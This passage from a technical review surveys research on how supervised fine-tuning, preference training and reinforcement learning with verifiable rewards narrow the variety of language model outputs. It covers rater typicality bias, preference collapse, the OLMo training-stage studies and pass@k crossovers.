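A token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 1.29, while one with probability 0.9 gets 0.004. Cross-entropy gives both a weight of 1.

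To counter forgetting, TOFU borrows a technique from an earlier loss called GEM. It fits the model's distribution at temperature 0.8 to the demonstrations. Users then sample at temperature 1, so the loss aims for more varied output than the demonstrations contain. If training ran to completion, GEM would give the same result as ordinary SFT followed by sampling at temperature 1.25 (1/0.8). Klypa and Cherednichenko note that real fine-tuning stops earlier, so the two can differ in practice.

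They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca and sampled ten responses of up to 64 tokens for each of 100 story openings and 129 short questions. The table shows Self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses to a prompt share words and phrases. It runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more variety.

| Model | Stories: before | Stories: SFT | Stories: TOFU | Questions: before | Questions: SFT | Questions: TOFU |
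|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 12.7 | 31.5 | 44.9 | 24.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 17.6 | 46.6 | 21.8 |

Ordinary SFT increased repetition in every case except Qwen3-8B's stories. That model tried to write out its reasoning even before fine-tuning, apparently because of earlier training. SFT also improved quality. On a five-point scale, a judging model's average score for Mistral's stories rose from 3.9 to 4.8 with SFT and to 4.6 with TOFU.

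Self-BLEU measures similarity in wording, which is a poor guide to similarity in meaning. On NoveltyBench, which groups similar answers together, TOFU raised Mistral's average from 6.6 to 8.2 different answers out of ten. Even 6.6 is far above the 2.9 reported for GPT-4o in the original NoveltyBench evaluation. The response lengths and prompts differed, but the gap suggests that SFT on Alpaca alone does not make a model as repetitive as some commercial models.

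In each of nine mathematics tests, TOFU raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct, but the average success rate fell in eight. Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled the ordinary SFT models at temperature 1 and the TOFU models at 0.3, so temperature may account for some of the difference.

GEM and the weighting of rare tokens each increased variety when used alone, and Klypa and Cherednichenko take this as support for both proposed causes. This is weak evidence, because either change would flatten almost any model's distribution, regardless of what had narrowed it. They saw similar trends when they repeated the experiments with UltraFeedback, keeping only the top-scoring response to each prompt. But both datasets are narrow, so the experiments did not test how much variety a broader one would have preserved. Karouzos and colleagues test that more directly by comparing Olmo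 3 models trained on different datasets.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Preference training can narrow output further if raters favour conventional answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) measures this tendency and calls it typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology studies, which have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper measures how typical a text is by the log-probability that a base model gives it.

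The main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, the more typical response, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability per token, tended to be rated more helpful. With typicality measured using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, being one standard deviation more typical than its rival multiplied a response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42. With another base model, GLM-4.5, the odds rose by a factor of 1.47. Such a response would therefore win about 59% of comparisons instead of 50%. The effect also appeared when the researchers analysed all 28,283 available pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness.

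However, two equally correct responses can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised response may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the measured effect may be a preference for good writing.

A second test covers four preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each. Five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, with the lowest rates on summaries rated by people. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the researchers did not match these pairs on correctness. Better responses may tend to be more probable, in which case the rates would exceed 50% even if raters cared only about quality. One dataset also used ratings from GPT-4 rather than people.

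### From familiar to repetitive

Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Putting this into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1. Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is constant, so the optimum is a sharpened version of the reference model. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect on the three jokes as halving the temperature did earlier.

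Biased ratings can narrow a model's output even if the reward model reproduces the ratings perfectly and training finds the exact optimum. Collecting more ratings from people with the same bias would not help, because the reward model would only learn the bias more accurately.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate. On the matched pairs, the researchers estimated α as 0.57 using Llama and 0.65 using GLM. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would sharpen the distribution drastically. But the estimate of α is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. If every answer has 100 tokens, the corresponding exponent is 1 + 0.57/(100 × 0.1), or about 1.06.

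The bias can still have a large effect on the choice between kinds of answer. Suppose the reference model tells puns and anecdotes equally often, and puns are one standard deviation more typical per token. Raters then favour puns at odds of 1.42. At β = 0.1, the odds of a pun at the optimum are 1.42¹⁰, or about 33, so 97% of the jokes are puns. The reference model is also usually the SFT model, so any sharpening starts from a distribution that the demonstrations may already have narrowed.

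### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Raters often disagree, and preference training can nearly eliminate the minority's choice. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the odds of A at the optimum are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, A gets 60% of the probability, the same as its share of the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98%.

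Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, in general, training with a KL penalty raises each answer's share of the raters to the power 1/β. They say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the model would give answer A at the optimum, again with an indifferent reference model.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
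|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Ratings can reduce variety in style even when raters have no preference. If 100 raters like two phrasings equally, they may easily split 51 to 49 by chance. A reward model that learned this accidental difference could lead the language model to use one phrasing almost exclusively.

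Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examine the effect of the reference model in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Even at β = 1, the optimum matches the raters' shares only if the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. Suppose 40% of raters prefer A to B, but the reference model gives A four times as often as B. The odds of A at the optimum are 4 × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7, so the model gives A 73% of the time although most raters prefer B. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the reference model's influence but amplifies the majority preference, and A's share drops to 6%. A β of about 0.23 would bring A's share to 40%, but other pairs would need other values.

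Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one answer almost no probability and the minority that prefers it has almost no influence. To look for this in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they generated two responses to each prompt. The reference model often gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

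Differences in length may explain large gaps in probability between two responses. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable. Comparing the probabilities of two exact texts therefore gives only weak evidence about how a model treats opinions. A model can express a view often even if each wording of it is very improbable.

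### Two ways to represent the minority

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching as a remedy, which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The objective becomes Σ π(y)[R(y) − ln π(y)], and its optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to e^R(y). If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the model gives A in 60% of the cases where it gives either, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns to them. They also prove that no other regulariser has this property, except those that differ only by terms that do not affect the optimum.

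However, the reference model also keeps the text fluent. Without it, OPT-1.3B wrote unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. A perplexity of 7 means that each token is, on average, as unpredictable as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model may score them inaccurately because it was trained only on real responses. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to text that is reasonably probable under the reference model and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

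This version brought the models' preferences between pairs of responses closer to the reward model's. The average KL divergence between the two sets of preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Although the models represented raters' preferences more accurately, their output became less diverse in the same runs. Entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT, and the responses more than doubled in length.

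Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate the two parts of the KL penalty:

KL(π‖π_ref) = cross-entropy of π relative to π_ref − entropy of π

The cross-entropy part of the KL penalty discourages text with low probability under the reference model, while the entropy part rewards variety. Normally β sets the strength of both. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy bonus its own weight, w, so that β controls only the cross-entropy penalty. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/w) × exp(R(y)/w). Setting w = 1 avoids amplifying the raters' shares, and a small β keeps the reference model's influence weak.

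The table compares the methods on the earlier example, in which 40% of raters prefer A and the reference model gives A 80% of the time.

| Training objective | Share of A at the optimum |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 73% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 6% |
| Preference matching | 40% |
| Soft Preference Learning, w = 1 and β = 0.1 | 43% |

Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined when w was large, and they got the best results with values well below 1. The ratio w/β acts like a temperature applied to complete answers. In chat tests with a Mistral 7B model, they compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at raised sampling temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of variety. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off on all nine combinations. When they added three other sampling methods, it beat all of them on six.

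One prompt asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At temperature 1.4 it used other names but sometimes produced fragments of code. With w/β = 2, Soft Preference Learning also varied the details and generated far fewer non-words, although one published example has a muddled plot.

They also tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt. Both methods used β = 0.1, and Soft Preference Learning used w = 0.11.

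| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 |

Varied output helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, and hurt elsewhere. Changing the sampling method can provide some of the benefit without retraining. When both methods used min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less probable than the most likely one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard problems from the more difficult MATH dataset.

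The settings in the table barely raise the probability of minority opinions. With w = 0.11 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the answer preferred by 60% of raters would still get 97.6% of the probability at the optimum, compared with 98.3% under DPO. Weights large enough to represent raters in proportion also reduce quality, at least with this method.

### When the majority answer is the right one

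Proportional representation is not always desirable. Suppose A is better than B, but 40% of raters misjudged the pair. A model that matches the raters would give the worse answer 40% of the time. Amplifying the majority corrects most of those mistakes, much as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. They report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the chat dataset they used, and they cite research attributing much of that disagreement to random noise. Xiao and colleagues likewise want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

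Differences in taste are hard to separate from raters' mistakes, because a 60–40 split over two poems produces the same fitted reward difference as a 60–40 split over two proofs. A developer who wants to preserve the differences in taste while filtering out the mistakes needs more information, such as whether the same raters would make the same choices again.

Even when people really do disagree, sampling answers in proportion to their preferences may not be the best way to convey the disagreement. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers are split 90–10 or 20–80. A model that matched those preferences would name only one dish in each reply, so the chain would have to ask many times to find the split. A single reply that stated the proportions would be more useful, even if the model gave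 the same reply every time.

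## Experiments that follow one model through its training stages

Narrow demonstrations and biased ratings could each make a model repetitive, and researchers cannot tell their effects apart by testing only the finished model. They can partly separate the two effects by measuring the variety of its output after each stage of training. They need the intermediate versions to do this, so they either train a model themselves or use the Allen Institute's OLMo models.

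### RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts

In an early experiment, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human choices between pairs of summaries and used it for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

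They scored the SFT and RLHF models' summaries on distinct n-grams, embedding distance and a logical measure that uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The NLI score rises when sentences from different summaries contradict each other more often. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied far less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but the two models' NLI scores did not differ meaningfully. RLHF may have left the claims in the summaries as varied as before, or the score may be too coarse to detect the change.

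Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's. To test whether the reward model alone caused this drop, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT output, in both wording and meaning. Selecting for high reward therefore does not fully explain the drop, and reinforcement learning seems to have contributed to it.

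When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the weight on the KL penalty, outputs for the same prompt varied even less, and performance also fell. A stronger penalty should preserve variety, since it holds the model closer to the more varied SFT model. With a very large β, the optimum is the SFT model itself, so this result probably reflects how training proceeded rather than the optimum of the objective. The main results also held for OPT, an older model family, at five sizes.

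The evidence for general instruction following is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues tested SFT and RLHF models from the AlpacaFarm project and found no meaningful differences in variety in their first experiments. They suspected that the measures were at fault, since these suit short answers better than long ones, and noted that RLHF models also tend to write longer answers. Another possible reason is that AlpacaFarm's SFT model was already repetitive before RLHF, because it had learned from the responses of a single tuned model, text-davinci-003. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF only with SFT, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had removed from the base model.

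### Variety in each token and in whole stories

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured variety after each training stage in a controlled series of models. They measured it separately for next-token predictions and complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. The overtrained OpenAI model whose stories all ended at a wedding party illustrates this difference.

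Two studies of story writing by OLMo 2 7B show how much the distinction can matter. For the first, *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) collected 53 prompts from a Reddit fiction forum, each with 50 stories by people. Base models often failed to produce a story, so they started every attempt with the first 20 tokens of a human story. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1.

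One of Peeperkorn and colleagues' measures, recall, estimates how much of the range of human stories a model covers. They convert all the stories to embeddings and draw a sphere around each generated story that reaches its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside at least one sphere. For both OLMo and OLMo 2, variety fell after SFT and again after DPO, but recall fell much more steeply after DPO. RLVR had little further effect. They concluded that DPO was mainly responsible for the loss. Because each of the 50 attempts had a different opening, some of the variety they measured came from the human authors.

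*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also studies story writing by OLMo 2, but it measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. Peeperkorn and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO had the larger effect on the same model. One explanation is that SFT mostly makes each next token more predictable, while DPO removes whole kinds of story. But the two studies also used different prompts, and neither tested this explanation directly.

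The ranking also depends on model size. For OLMo 2 13B, SFT reduced the branching factor by 14.9% and DPO reduced it by 25.6%. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute's report on these models, both sizes used the same SFT data mixture, so different demonstrations cannot explain the reversal. The DPO data may have differed between the two sizes, because some of the responses came from the model being trained.

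Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety in OLMo 2 7B's responses without embeddings. They gave a separate base model a prompt and nine of OLMo's ten responses to it, then measured how hard the tenth was to predict, in bits per byte. The tenth is easy to predict if the responses repeat one another. They averaged this measure over many orderings of the responses and multiplied it by a coherence score, so that random text would not count as variety. On open-ended requests, the final score fell at every training stage, from OLMo's base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR.

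This supports the general pattern, but the score also falls when each response is predictable on its own, even if the responses differ from one another. The base model received its prompts without a chat format, so part of its higher score may come from text that didn't answer the request.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues conducted the fullest study of the stages, comparing 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from the same base model. The Think models, which reason before answering, went through SFT on reasoning by two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages, but their SFT data contained about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, with the reasoning removed. The six RL-Zero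 models skipped SFT and DPO and learned only through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. They removed any reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows what percentage of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored, and what percentage remained at the end. The RL-Zero column is an average over the six models.

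| Task | Think: SFT, DPO, RL | Think: left | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL | Instruct: left | RL-Zero: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38 | −38, −23, −5 | 34 | 93 |
| Stories | −56, −6, −1 | 37 | −49, −9, −4 | 37 | 100 |
| Conversations on contested topics | −75, −3, +1 | 22 | −65, −11, −1 | 22 | 95 |
| Very short news summaries | −80, −6, +6 | 20 | −37, −44, 0 | 18 | 94 |
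| Grade-school mathematics | −64, −6, 0 | 30 | −39, +21, −37 | 45 | 95 |
| Writing Python functions | −73, −7, +9 | 28 | −73, −4, 0 | 23 | 105 |
| Predicting a program's output | −60, −8, +6 | 38 | −9, −63, −3 | 26 | 103 |

In the Think line, SFT accounted for nearly all of the loss of diversity. The Instruct line fell to a similar level in two large steps. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as varied as about 3.4 completely different ones, while 16 from either finished model were as varied as about 1.8.

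In the Instruct line, SFT accounts for a larger loss of diversity than DPO in nine of the 15 tasks, including story writing. Karouzos and colleagues describe the line as collapsing at DPO, which is true only of the other six tasks, including news summaries and predicting a program's output. The story-writing result for Olmo 3 Instruct therefore differs from the one Peeperkorn and colleagues reported for OLMo 2.

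These comparisons also depend on whether each stage's loss is measured against the base model's variety or against the variety left when that stage began. DPO comes after SFT, so it has less variety left to remove. On average, the Instruct model had 62% of the base model's variety before DPO and lost another 23 percentage points during it. That is about 37% of what it had left, about the same proportion that SFT removed.

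### When SFT restored variety

The Instruct figures for SFT need careful interpretation because that training started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. The Think model then had 38% of the base model's variety, and training on the Instruct data raised that to 62%. Variety increased in 13 of the 15 tasks, and the median recovery was 40% of what the Think model had lost.

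The model that went through this stage therefore became more varied, even though the table appears to show a 38% loss. This is good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model. A model that has learned from two teachers can become more varied when trained on a broader set of examples. Skobelev and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned repetitive models on large samples of human answers.

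Not all of the recovered variety was useful. In one news summarisation task, a language model judge preferred the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries 97% of the time after SFT, compared with 20% for the Instruct model at the same stage.

### Reinforcement learning with and without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety, which shows that reinforcement learning need not cause a large loss. Their training had no KL penalty, so a model that gives only one answer to each prompt could be optimal. The runs evidently ended far from such an optimum.

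They may have stayed varied partly because training changed them less. On grade-school mathematics, their first answers were correct 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judging model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred those of the finished Think and Instruct models in 97% of comparisons.

The RL-Zero models also differ widely around this average. On a set of general instructions, three of the six lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's variety, while the other three lost almost none. On predicting a program's output, the model trained on instruction following had about twice the base model's embedding distance (0.49 against 0.24). Its answers were over-dispersed relative to the base model's, but a wider spread isn't necessarily better when each question has one correct answer.

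When reinforcement learning followed SFT and DPO, it changed variety only slightly on average, increasing it in the Think line and reducing it in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had little variety left to lose and that training without a KL penalty allowed some neglected answers to reappear. The second part of this explanation is untested because they had no matching run with a penalty.

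### Less variety in meaning, but not always in wording

Averaged over the 15 tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the Instruct model. The n-gram score, which measures wording, stayed about the same or rose. The contrast was sharpest for stories, which were more varied in wording in both finished models than in the base model but much more alike in meaning. Sixteen stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen from either finished model were as varied as 2.6.

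Some of the rise in the n-gram score may not reflect greater differences between stories. The measure pools all 16 texts, so a story that repeats its own phrases also lowers the score. Peeperkorn and colleagues noted that base models often become repetitive when asked for stories, and a low temperature can make this worse. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. When they instead sampled base-model stories at temperature 1, with a much stricter cut-off for improbable tokens, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.36, still well below the finished Think model's 0.80.

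Other measures of wording give mixed results. Peeperkorn and colleagues compared n-grams across stories and found less variety after tuning in all five model families they tested. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, found that vocabulary became more varied after tuning, while meaning became less varied and sentence structure narrowed even more. The loss of variety in meaning is therefore the more consistent finding, and whether wording also narrows depends on the measure.

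Even the finding about meaning depends heavily on embeddings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports a test in which people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity in meaning. Their ratings correlated at only 0.42 with the similarity of whole-response embeddings. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61.

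Karouzos and colleagues also measured contradiction between answers, using a version of the NLI score in which 1 is neutral and higher values mean that answers contradict each other more than they agree. On contested topics, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's embedding distance fell by 78% on this task, yet its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or was inconsistent. Either way, the 78% fall does not mean that 78% of the opinions disappeared. Small differences in the NLI scores deserve little weight, because the classifier compares sentences by their position in each answer, which is a crude way to compare long texts.

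### Answers without the reasoning

The Think and Instruct lines differ in format as well as training data. Writing out its reasoning may lead a model to give the same answer each time, in which case skipping the reasoning would restore variety. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each Think model's response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to the answer.

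In the twelve tasks other than summarisation, removing the reasoning did not change the average variety of the finished Think model's answers. Their embedding distance averaged 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model. Without reasoning, stories became a little more varied, with embedding distance rising from 0.20 to 0.25, while Python functions became less varied. Accuracy fell sharply on harder tasks, such as algebra, where the share of problems solved on the first attempt dropped from 77% to 49%.

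Karouzos and colleagues say that diversity did not recover in any task, but their own detailed results for summaries show otherwise.

| Summarisation task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning | Wins against reference summaries, with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| News articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
| Very short news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% → 74% |

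For summaries of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning closed 84% of the gap in embedding distance between the Think model and the base model. But the judging model rated these summaries much lower, so much of the added variety may have come from poor summaries. The finished Think model had learned to reason before answering, so removing that step puts it in an unfamiliar situation. The test still makes it unlikely that the reasoning format causes most of the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues compared only final answers, so the test doesn't measure how varied the reasoning was.

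### Why researchers blame different stages

Differences in tasks, measures, model sizes and denominators explain part of the disagreement, and differences in training data probably explain more. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute repetitive stories to DPO, while Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, trace an early loss of diversity on reasoning problems to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how broad the SFT data are. In their account, data from two teachers with similar outputs are narrow, so most of the diversity is lost during SFT and little remains for DPO to remove. Broader data preserve more diversity through SFT, so DPO can remove more.

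The Olmo 3 results fit this account, but they don't isolate the effect of data. The Instruct line differed from the Think line in its sources, format and starting point, and its preference data included some multi-turn conversations and some pairs judged by a GPT model. Nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data, so the study cannot show how much variety that data would have removed on its own. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune copies of one base model on equally large datasets that differ only in the number of sources, then apply the same DPO to each copy.

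The shared history also weakens Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that data determine when a model loses variety but not how much it has left at the end. They base this on both lines ending with about a third of the base model's variety. However, the Instruct model started from the Think model's weights after SFT, drew on the same pool of prompts for DPO, and went through the same kind of reinforcement learning. Two unrelated models might not have ended up so close together.

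Sampling temperature matters less. The main comparison used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. At the recommended settings, which also include the stricter cut-off, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so its output is normally somewhat more varied than the main comparison shows. This difference is small compared with a loss of 62%. Karouzos and colleagues did not repeat the test with the tuned models, whose variety might also rise at temperature 1.

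Answer length is harder to rule out. Karouzos and colleagues found that tasks with longer answers did not consistently have more or less variety, but they averaged over all the models. Their comparison therefore doesn't address Kirk and colleagues' concern that tuning may change the length of a model's answers and, with it, the score.

Every Olmo 3 model in the study had 7 billion parameters. In OLMo 2, the training stage with the larger effect on the branching factor was different at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the shares of the loss of diversity due to SFT and DPO may differ even in a larger Olmo 3 model.

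## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

When a model learns from ratings, dropping some answers may be justified, because people may have rated them lower for their quality. This is largely not an issue for mathematics and programming problems in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program gives every correct answer the same reward. If training makes one correct answer much more common than another, a difference in reward is not the cause, and the optimum with a KL penalty would have kept their original proportions.

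Most researchers in this area use pass@k, which measures how many problems a model can solve when given many attempts. A few count how many different correct answers it gives to the same problem. The two measures can give different results, because a model that solves every problem the same way each time has a perfect pass@k but no variety.

### Where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. On all six mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME 2024 competition, the trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark,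 the largest base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and visual problems, although those experiments started from models that were already instruction-tuned.

The curves can cross because pass@k is sensitive to small probabilities. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to once in 10,000, that chance falls to 2.5%, while pass@1 on the problem drops by about one percentage point. In an example from Minerva, RLVR increased both the number of problems that the model almost always solved and the number that it never solved.

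Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the grade-school problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point.

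They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. As one piece of evidence, they found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, presumably because the solutions came from another model.

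### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning can produce a similar trade-off. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on worked solutions for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. On grade-school problems, Gemma's solutions came to share the same final answers, the same sequences of arithmetic operations and similar wording.

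They explain the trade-off with a formula. Let e be the chance of failing a problem in one attempt. Averaged over problems, the chance of failing twice is

average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e between problems

A model can make fewer errors on average than another and still solve fewer problems when given two attempts, if it fails on the same problems each time.

Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the model improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The decline was milder in a larger model. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broader set of reasoning problems, pass@k still rose, but more slowly.

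*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in RL-trained models. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly improved along with pass@1. This is compatible with the curves from Yue and colleagues, which usually cross at a larger k. It is also compatible with the SFT results from Dang and colleagues. They compared late versions of a model with early ones, and a late version can be worse than an early one but still better than the model before training.

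### How firm the crossovers are

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossover, because every point on a curve reuses the same samples. Yang's test requires simultaneous evidence that the trained model is ahead at some small k and behind at a larger one. Yang applied it to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had analysed. The curves for all four crossed, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed the test. It passed narrowly, and failed after a correction for testing several models.

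There may be a crossover even when the test doesn't detect one. In simulations based on one of Yang's other models, the test detected a real crossover only 14% of the time, even with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each.

The limit on response length can also create or hide a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained from hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR, and unfinished attempts counted as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, one without statistical support at 16,000, and one with it at 32,000.

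Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. Their starting models had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they were not strictly base models. The table gives changes in percentage points, and its last column is calculated from Yang's other figures.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Solved only by starting model | Solved only by trained model |
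|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

The crossovers for the two smaller models passed the test. AceReason stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 128, and Skywork ended level with its own. Crossovers are therefore common but not inevitable, and losses and gains can cancel out in the pass@128 score.

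### Why some problems become unsolvable

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses should occur mostly on problems the original model rarely solves. If its success rate is 1%, a group of eight attempts will contain no correct answer 92% of the time. The model may then settle on a wrong approach before it produces a right one.

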